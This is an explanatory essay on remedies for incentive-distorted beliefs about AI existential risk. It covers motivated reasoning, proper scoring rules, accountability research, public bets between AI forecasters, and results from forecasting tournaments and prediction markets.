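# Remedies for beliefs about AI risk that are distorted by incentives

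## How incentives distort beliefs about AI risk, and what a remedy must do

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence is, and many of the people whose opinions carry weight have a stake in the answer, such as company shares, a research grant, a cause or a reputation. They argue most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Researchers, forecasters and critics have proposed remedies aimed mainly at incentive-distorted beliefs, which are beliefs that have moved away from the evidence because of what their holders stand to gain or lose. Some remedies ask people to bet money on their claims or to write down their predictions before the results come in. Others bring opponents together in one study, collect opinions anonymously, or limit what a funder or employer may control.

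Psychologists call the mental process behind it motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has reason to want. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the experiments and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and search memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that the search is one-sided. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their past successes than of their failures. Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If so, motivated reasoning is easiest where evidence is thin and plausible arguments are plentiful, which is largely true of forecasts about machines that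 nobody has built yet.

Incentives can push people to overestimate AI risk or to underestimate it. An employee of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, may hold equity that a forced halt would wipe out, which is a reason to believe the risk is small. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues against cynics who say that talk of danger advertises a powerful product or invites rules that shut out rivals. If they are right, the company may also gain from alarm. A safety researcher's grants and a safety charity's donations depend on the danger looking serious. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for ten years would lose standing by deciding it was unlikely, as would a professor known for ridiculing the idea who decided it was likely. People can suggest a motive like these for anyone, so suggesting one does little to show that a belief is distorted.

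### Belief, speech and selection

An incentive can distort what the public hears by changing what people believe, what they are willing to say, or which people and studies get hired, funded and heard. Each of these effects needs a different remedy.

A researcher with unvested shares who reads two papers on whether models deceive their users may sincerely find the reassuring one more careful. From outside, she looks much like a colleague who is privately worried and says otherwise. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out a similar ambiguity in experiments where people appear to overrate the chances of outcomes they like. They may hold those beliefs, or they may be misreporting as a rational response to the way the task pays them, because they already have a stake in the outcome. For example, a shareholder who would lose money from strict regulation might bet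 on regulation as insurance, whatever she thinks its chances are. The paper proposes an indirect way of inferring beliefs to distinguish the two explanations.

Incentives can distort what people say without changing what they believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although, as Alexander tells it, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. A person who signs such a clause may keep an accurate belief and never voice it. Speakers may also adjust what they say to suit their audience. In the political experiment of *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), senders chose messages for receivers whose party they knew, and some senders earned money if the receivers rated them truthful. Payment made the senders less truthful, by 7.3 percentage points, because they fitted their messages to the receiver's party. The receivers did not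 rate them lower for it. If readers of claims about AI are like those receivers, the public will not correct for a speaker's incentives without help.

Selection can distort a company's beliefs about risk even if no employee practices self-deception or keeps quiet about their concerns. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* imagines a firm in which nobody would accept a 10% risk of extinction, but in which seeing the risk requires knowing three separate facts. If each fact is held by a different team, the teams are discouraged from talking, and the people who work out the risk leave, the remaining staff can all sincerely believe that the risk is acceptable. This is a thought experiment and offers no data on how often companies behave this way. In a real case of departure, Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned from the developer Anthropic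 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. His exit removed one financial motive from his public warnings, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer worried researcher. Funders' decisions about whose research to support have similar effects.

A gap between groups is therefore weak evidence about which channel produced it. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. These averages could arise because working on safety makes people worried, for good reasons or bad, or because worried people go into safety.

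A remedy for one channel does not automatically help another. An anonymous survey may let people speak freely without correcting a distorted belief. Sometimes the aims conflict. The post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* asks AI companies to stop giving shares to the staff who judge whether their models are dangerous. A reply under the post objected that an alarm is more believable when it comes from evaluators with equity, because raising it could cost them money. Both points have merit, since the shares that would make a warning credible also give the evaluator a reason not to conclude that one is needed. The case for cash looks stronger where the aim is to improve the judgement itself.

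### Measuring accuracy

When events settle a question, the accuracy of forecasts can be calculated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so about 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half the events in a set each have a 10% chance of happening and the other half a 50% chance. A forecaster who says 30% every time is calibrated, and so is one who gives each event its correct probability, but the second forecaster knows more about the events.

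The Brier score also rewards that extra knowledge. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. In the example above, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, and the more discerning one averages 0.17. Some studies add up the squared errors for both outcomes, so their scores run from 0 to 2. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) uses this scale and gives the example of a 75% forecast that comes true, which scores 0.125, twice its score on the single-event version.

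The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by stating their true probability. The proof is short. Say a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

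Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and announces q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when q = p, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for announcing 70% and 0.25 for announcing 90%. Other natural-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and the same forecaster would do best to announce 100%.

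A proper scoring rule encourages honest reports only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. Suppose that sounding alarmed also brings in donations, worth b times q in the same units as the score. The forecaster now wants to minimise (q − p)² − bq, and the best report is q = p + b/2. With b at 0.2, a person who believes 70% says 80%. If reassurance pleases investors, the sign reverses and the best report is below p. A proper scoring rule also elicits whatever the forecaster believes, distorted or not. If owning shares has moved someone from 20% to 5%, the rule rewards them for saying 5%. Only the outcomes, over many questions, can expose the error and give them a reason to correct it.

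The largest claims about AI may never produce outcomes that can be used to judge forecasters. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, and survival would reveal little about who forecast well. If humanity gets through the century, a person who put catastrophe at 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a person who put it at 1% gets 0.0001. Differences on a few ordinary questions would outweigh that gap, and the result would come too late to use.

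Intelligence agencies have faced milder forms of the same problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list seven common objections to judging analysts by their accuracy, and several apply to AI. A sound warning can look false because people acted on it, as some still argue happened with the Y2K computer bug. Deadlines are arbitrary, so it is unclear whether to count a Sovietologist as wrong if in 1988 he expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years but not within five. A forecast of a policy's effects can't be checked if the government never adopts the policy. Analysts can also use what Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, that overstating the graver danger is reasonable if nothing else will produce the right policy. Whatever the political merits of that defence, an analyst who uses it gives up on stating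 true probabilities. Supporters of scoring answer that rough measures with known limitations are much better than none. This seems right, provided nobody mistakes a score on near-term questions for a score on extinction.

### Accuracy, agreement, candour and trust

Because accuracy is hard to observe, studies of remedies often measure related outcomes instead, such as agreement (whether people's stated views move closer together), candour (whether people say what they believe) or public trust (whether listeners believe them). Any of these can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls. For example, two camps can agree by meeting halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. Trust can also fail to reflect candour. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, receivers rated the less truthful senders no lower than the others.

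Alexander's case against the corporate-plot theory shows how easily sincerity can be confused with accuracy. He notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, quit Google in 2023 to warn the public. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, and against the idea that company profits explain them. It is much weaker evidence that the probabilities are right. Company leaders' skill at forecasting has to be judged by their track record, and someone may have sincerely formed a mistaken belief in 2013 and spent the thirteen years since building a reputation on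 it.

### When having to answer for a judgement improves it

Many remedies work by making people answer for what they say. In 1999 the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and found mixed effects. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) restates the review's framework, in which people feel accountable when someone is watching, when others can trace an act or a result to them, when they expect to give reasons, or when they expect consequences from an evaluation. The effect can be good or bad, depending on the type of accountability, the setting and the task.

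Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. It also helps if they think the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. If the audience seems illegitimate, people can hold more firmly to their position or stop trying.

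A 1989 experiment, *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, shows why. Subjects who knew the audience's views and had no earlier commitments shifted towards those views. Subjects who did not know the audience's views thought more flexibly and tried to anticipate objections. Those already committed to a position spent most of their effort defending it. Kunda also reports that telling people they would have to justify a judgement reduced bias only when they were told before they saw the evidence. Even careful thought can backfire, since accountable subjects in one study she reviews gave more weight to irrelevant information.

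People who speak publicly about AI risk mostly do so under conditions that don't encourage accuracy. They know what their employer, donors or followers think, and anyone who has published a probability of doom has a position to defend. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a copy meeting with real advertising-agency staff and found that accountability could lead even experienced professionals to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

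Earlier researchers were especially doubtful about holding people accountable for results rather than for the quality of their reasoning. A ten-month forecasting tournament run by Chang and colleagues gives some reason to revise that view. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to different kinds of accountability on geopolitical questions. On a 0-to-2 scale where lower is better, the averaged forecasts scored 0.28 for people accountable only for accuracy, 0.33 for those accountable only for their reasoning, and 0.30 for those accountable for both. A group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but that larger gap deserves less weight because assignment to the group was not random and its members had no training. (Training made no detectable difference in a separate comparison.) Accountability for accuracy can therefore work when questions resolve within months and people learn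 how they did, but forecasts of a catastrophe decades away meet neither condition.

### Norms in place of personal virtue

One response is to stop relying on the good character of the people making the claims. The essay *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumours that a perfect reasoner would use, and science is similarly strict about what it admits, which makes it slower to reach conclusions than its most far-sighted members. Svante Arrhenius, for example, estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before anything like a consensus emerged. Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried about AI, thinks the strictness is usually justified, because everyone has biases and conflicts of interest, and personal virtue "isn't as verifiable or scalable" as norms like peer review, reproducibility and preregistration (recording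 predictions or an analysis plan in a fixed, dated form before the results are known).

The argument is strong for the belief channel. If other people can check the work, they need not find out whether a researcher's shares or grants have biased her thinking. The argument is weaker for selection, because a study can follow every norm and still be the only one that anybody chose to fund. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out eight principles in the same spirit, including radical transparency, adversarial testing of claims and audits of uncertainty. Outsiders can check whether a researcher has followed rules like these, but they would have to compare her beliefs with outcomes to tell whether those beliefs have become more accurate.

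Cotra thinks such conservative norms have a serious chance of getting people killed when applied to AI, because the technology changes faster than anyone can study it. Her example comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In a randomised trial, METR found that early-2025 AI tools seemed to make open-source programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design failed because participants who feared being assigned to work without AI dropped out or changed what they worked on. She still sees a chance of a consensus firm enough to support technical standards in time, partly because rapid progress also quickly settles questions people used to debate, such as whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet.

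## Public bets between people who disagree

In a public bet, two people who disagree choose a claim that can later be checked, and each agrees to pay if they turn out to be wrong. Supporters hope that people will think harder when they have something to lose, and that losers will admit their mistakes publicly. A bet can also make people more honest about what they already believe without making those beliefs more accurate, and most of the evidence is about honesty.

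### How a bet is built

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They disagreed about how soon AI would match the generality of human intelligence. That question was too vague to bet on, so they bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten specific tasks by the end of 2027. The easier tasks include following the plot of an unseen film. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help.

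Marcus and Brundage then had to write resolution criteria, the conditions that decide the bet. A task counts if a system could do it with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has built that system. A panel of judges acceptable to both men has broad discretion over the rest. They had to narrow one task, turning published proofs into a form a computer can check, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. Some bettors do without a neutral judge. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes a bet on whether AI will transform the world economy by 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan, the other bettor, considers a dramatic change plausible.

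The bet is at odds of 10 to 1. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Someone who risks a to win b breaks even when the chance of winning is a/(a + b). On the money alone, Brundage should want this bet only if he thinks the chance of eight tasks is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, and Marcus should want it if he thinks the chance is lower than that. Marcus could accept even if he thought Brundage would probably win, and the two men added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

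Accepting a bet shows which side of the break-even probability a person is on, but not how far from it they are. Bettors can fix this by also stating their probabilities, as Remmelt and a trader named Marcus (not Gary Marcus) did in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt risked $5,000 to win $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026, which breaks even at a one in six chance of a crash. He put his chance of winning at about a quarter and the trader put it at about 4%, so both expected to make money.

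After the deadline, the loser pays and, for the bet to work, must also concede in public. The concession may matter more than the payment. Marcus and Brundage pledged to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The credibility of Brundage's 91% figure therefore depends largely on his willingness to look wrong.

### Betting on catastrophe

Someone who makes an ordinary bet on human extinction can't collect if she wins. The forum post *Betting on bad futures* explains an alternative that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The other party pays her now, and she repays a larger sum if the world still exists at the deadline.

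How much larger depends on her fear and on the price of money. Suppose she receives one unit today and promises to repay R units in T years. She thinks catastrophe will come first with probability p, and she could otherwise borrow at a yearly interest rate r. She expects to repay with probability 1 − p, and each unit she repays is worth only 1/(1 + r)^T today. She breaks even when

(1 − p)R / (1 + r)^T = 1, which gives R = (1 + r)^T / (1 − p).

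With a 20% risk of catastrophe, 5% interest and ten years, R is 2.04. For someone who sees no risk it is 1.63, so the two can agree on any repayment between those figures. But repaying 2.04 after ten years amounts to 7.4% interest a year. Someone with no fear of AI who needed a loan and couldn't borrow for less than 7.4% would accept the same terms. The 20% risk adds only about 2.4 percentage points to the annual interest rate, and people's borrowing costs easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to AI.

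The best-known real case has this weakness. In 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects badly designed AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if such an AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, and Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan says he sees it primarily as a bet that interest rates after inflation will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

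He is right about that. If Yudkowsky could borrow at 2% above inflation, the bet's terms would make sense for him only if he put the risk at 35% or more. If he had to pay 5% above inflation, a risk of 6% would be enough, and at 5.5% the terms would make sense even if he saw no risk. Yudkowsky's public writing is much better evidence of what he thinks than the bet is.

A bet with a shorter deadline reveals more about beliefs, because interest has less time to build up. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 after inflation if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years amounts to interest of at least 19% a year. If Colbourn could borrow at between 2% and 5.5%, he would need to put the risk at about 38% to 46% for the deal to pay. That range is much narrower than Yudkowsky's, and the bet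 would be revealing if money were Colbourn's reason for making it.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a bet that Vasco Grilo made with Colbourn in 2024. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn promised to pay €20,000 plus inflation if Grilo or any heir was alive at the end of 2027. Readers objected that Colbourn could have taken out a loan, given the money to PauseAI and repaid perhaps €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because his income was irregular, that he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, and that his major motivation was signalling, or putting his money where his mouth was. One reader thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when the bettor hopes to make up the expected loss in publicity for a cause. That seems fair. Seeking publicity is legitimate,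 but when it is part of the reason for a bet, nobody can work out the bettor's probability from the terms.

Repayment is another difficulty. Colbourn was told that a contract with his house as security would probably not be enforceable. He could lock the money away, but then he would have no extra money to use before the catastrophe he expected, which was the point of paying him first. A person who sincerely expects to be dead by 2028 also has less reason than most to protect a reputation for paying debts. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive 60% of the promised sum to come out ahead, and he expected 90% based on what he knew of Colbourn, but strangers would find it harder to agree to such a bet.

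### What happened to the bets on AI progress

Bets about what AI will be able to do, or how its makers will fare, are easier to settle, and several already have been. In April 2022 a forum post claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become capable of extremely dangerous things in three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached before 2026. The milestones included scores above set levels on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a billion-dollar training run and a robot that could reliably wash dishes.

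Two people took the bet. Matthew Barnett announced in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023. Tamay Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, two years before the deadline, and both paid.

Barnett also changed his wider view, though perhaps not because of the bet. In December 2022, his *Updating my AI timelines* put his median date for transformative AI at 2047, after he had modified his views "substantially" over a few months. (He counted AI as transformative once the world economy grew by more than 30% in a year.) His reasons included his experience with ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built, the returns to larger training runs, and almost everyone else revising in the same direction. He did not list the bet. In a comment on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he blamed the likely loss on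 two mistakes. His timelines had been too long, and he had designed the bet without noticing that he would lose if past trends merely continued.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky recorded odds without staking any money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put 8% on an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky put at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano calculated how much "epistemic credit" each of them could earn. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit (log₂ of 16/8), because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano did. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

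Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the standard by scoring 35 out of 42 on the 2025 olympiad, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Before that, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had argued over whether a newer model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems after the contest, until Christiano ruled that the system had to exist beforehand. The market resolved to yes in December 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

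Christiano had said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The thread notes his confirmation but gives no new figures from him. He had also warned that the question mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter thought that observers should shift their trust towards the winner by only about 5%, since the bet compared a few hours' thought on each side rather than two developed theories of AI, and Christiano largely agreed. After the gold, another reader admitted losing track of what the disagreement had been about. Both men had called the event unlikely, so Yudkowsky's win shows only that his forecast was better by a factor of two on one question.

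The bet on an AI market crash is also effectively over. Remmelt needed at least two of three things to happen: annual revenue at OpenAI below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue at Anthropic below $400 million in either year, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. By early 2026 the two AI companies had passed their thresholds for both years, so he could no longer win, and the trader asked him for payment. Remmelt had already cut his estimated chance of winning to one in eight and said he would honour the bet, but he still thought a crash fairly likely. He had reason not to take the result as a refutation, because from the start he had expected a crash to come through investment and thought the subscription revenue he was betting on might largely hold up.

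Public bets can't test other people's forecasts if those people decline to bet. In 2022 Elon Musk predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Marcus proposed a $100,000 wager with five tests, of which AI would have to pass three. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that others raised the pool to $500,000 and that Musk did not respond. Musk later predicted AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus proposed another bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. AI Forecast Ledger now grades that prediction as missed. Musk's silence is poor evidence of disbelief, although Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should bet if he believed what he said. The sum was trivial to him, and accepting would mostly have given his critics attention.

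The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage runs for another year. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that forecast is nearly two years old and is a poor guide to his chances now.

### Do stakes change answers or beliefs?

A handful of bets cannot show whether betting improves judgement, because the people who bet chose to do so. Experiments with political surveys provide better evidence. American Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as how the economy has done under a president of one party. If they believe their answers, a small payment for accuracy should change them little.

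Money makes a large difference to how partisans answer factual questions about politics. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran two experiments on this for *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In one, described in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), some respondents entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances. The partisan gap was smaller in this group than in a control group that answered the same questions without a reward. Across the two experiments, small payments for correct answers and for answering "don't know" sharply reduced the gap, and Bullock and colleagues concluded that it "may be more illusory than real".

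Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found much the same for reports of economic conditions in two nationally representative surveys. An on-screen appeal to be accurate, with no payment, also reduced the partisan differences significantly, so a reminder that the question has a right answer is apparently enough for some people.

Marginal Revolution took Bullock's result to mean that respondents don't believe what they say. That fits someone who knows a figure that makes her party look bad but gives a more favourable answer anyway. Other respondents may not know the answer and guess in their party's favour. Bullock and colleagues found that people often recognise their own ignorance, and in a later interview for Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?*, John Bullock said the gap collapses with "even the slightest encouragement"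 to say "I don't know". Still others may not have stopped to think. The New York Times, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Paying Survey Respondents Could Mean Better Answers* (2016), suggested that the payment, a dollar or two, made people think harder. In each case, payment removes careless or insincere answers but gives nobody new evidence, so any remaining gap could be sincere disagreement, which the experiments did little to change.

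Some of the public disagreement over AI may be partisan cheering of the same kind, and making people pay for errors would probably reduce it. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers already knew the right answers and could score them at once, while nobody can do that for a forecast about 2040. Their respondents also had almost nothing to lose by abandoning the party line in a survey. An AI company employee with equity, or a campaigner with donors, has a great deal to lose, and a dollar or two would not outweigh it.

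*Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (Cerf, Matz and MacIver, 2023) reports two field studies in which people traded on climate-related events. Participants became more concerned about climate change, more supportive of action against it and better informed about it. The changes depended on how well people's bets did in only one of the studies. These studies are better evidence than the survey experiments that betting can change minds. But greater concern doesn't necessarily mean more accurate beliefs, and if winners and losers shift alike, the cause may be the attention that trading demands rather than losing money. Climate markets also settle quickly on measured quantities, so traders are corrected many times, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu were corrected once.

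### Small sums, unequal wealth and poor proxies

Critics often complain that the sums in AI bets are too small to make anyone more careful, which is probably right for people with careers at stake. The trader who bet against Remmelt said that larger amounts force people to be at least a little more serious, and that he had offered to bet more.

A reader replied that a stake's share of the bettor's income matters more than its amount. Remmelt agreed and said his own income was not high. Unequal wealth distorts both which bets happen and how seriously people take them. A student may have to refuse good odds because she can't afford to lose, while a millionaire can accept bad odds for the attention. Setting stakes as a share of income would help. Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided the problem by recording probabilities without betting money, but this left only their reputations at stake.

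Remmelt also called his bet a hedge. After a crash, he would have spent the winnings on organising communities to resist weakened AI companies, so he had reason to accept odds worse than his beliefs justified, like the shareholder who bets on regulation as insurance. He later estimated the chance of a crash at one in eight, below the one in six at which the bet broke even.

Bettors have struggled most to answer the objection that the events they can bet on are poor proxies for what they disagree about. Critics told Barnett and Besiroglu that their offer did not contradict the post they were attacking, because someone could agree that there was a 30% chance of dangerous AI within a few years and still refuse an even bet on two milestones. One reader pointed out that an AI could take over every country on earth without being able to wash dishes. Barnett himself thought that good benchmark scores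 were a long way from transforming the economy, so losing a bet on benchmarks did not commit him to believing that transformation was close. He also replied that good concrete bets on AI timelines are extremely hard to devise, and invited his critics to suggest better ones.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble. They looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk a surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days", so they settled for betting on the olympiad, which neither had thought about especially hard.

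## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

A bet like the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky compares two people on one question, whereas a forecasting tournament scores many people on many questions, which gradually shows who tends to be right. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that Philip Tetlock began testing experts' forecasts after he noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going.

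### From scores to a track record

Tournament organisers write questions with resolution criteria and deadlines, and participants answer with probabilities. Once a question resolves, the organisers score each forecast with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. A prize for first place alone would undermine the incentive to report honest probabilities, since a forecaster's best chance of beating several hundred rivals is to make extreme forecasts and get lucky.

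Forecasters need to be scored on many questions because luck usually affects the result of a single question more than skill does. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it does not. Her average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about nine times as large. She would need roughly 340 independent questions of this kind for her expected lead to be twice its standard error.

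The organisers can also combine the forecasts. Under the Brier score, the gain from averaging has an exact size:

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts.

If two people forecast 50% and 90% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the members' average score, and it gains most when they disagree. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the members share, such as one that comes from all of them holding shares in AI companies or depending on the same safety funder.

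In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If the price is 70 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to make 10 cents per contract by buying, which pushes the price up. The price works like an average of traders' estimates, weighted by the money they bet, and traders who are often right end up with more money to trade.

These crowd forecasts are usually well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. The researchers also found systematic errors in some high-stakes areas. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 327,000 contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varied with the subject, the time left before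 resolution and the size of the trades. Good calibration overall is therefore only weak evidence that a market about AI in 2050 would be well calibrated.

Clear questions take a lot of effort to write, and Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that this makes AI "a bit of a bad fit for forecasting". Question writers can ask several overlapping questions about a vague idea and combine them into an index, but this takes more work and forecasters can find it dull. Someone also has to rule on the outcome. According to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), Kalshi leaves this to a review committee, while Polymarket has a two-hour window for challenges and a process for disputes.

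### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the largest tournament on existential risk. Its 169 participants were either experts in relevant fields or superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. They forecast and debated in four stages, and the institute designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

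By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to four AI outcomes that then occurred. Three were scores on language-model tests, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| AI outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
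|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every outcome in the table two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes were not independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Multiplying the four ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, would therefore overstate the evidence for them. It is fairer to say that the experts were less wrong about the speed of that improvement.

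On climate technology, expecting rapid progress made the experts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts did so by more. Perhaps the AI experts understood their field better, or perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study and this expectation happened to be right for AI.

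Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. This result is useful to anyone worried about incentives, because a trend line doesn't depend on who employs the forecaster, and people whose forecasts depart from it can reasonably be asked why.

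The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found no statistically significant correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. With only 38 questions, and only some of those about AI, the analysis could easily have missed a real link. Still, the tournament does not support the claim that the best forecasters have shown the danger to be either small or large. The choice of whom to trust matters a great deal. In Forecasting Research Institute work with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned experts put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

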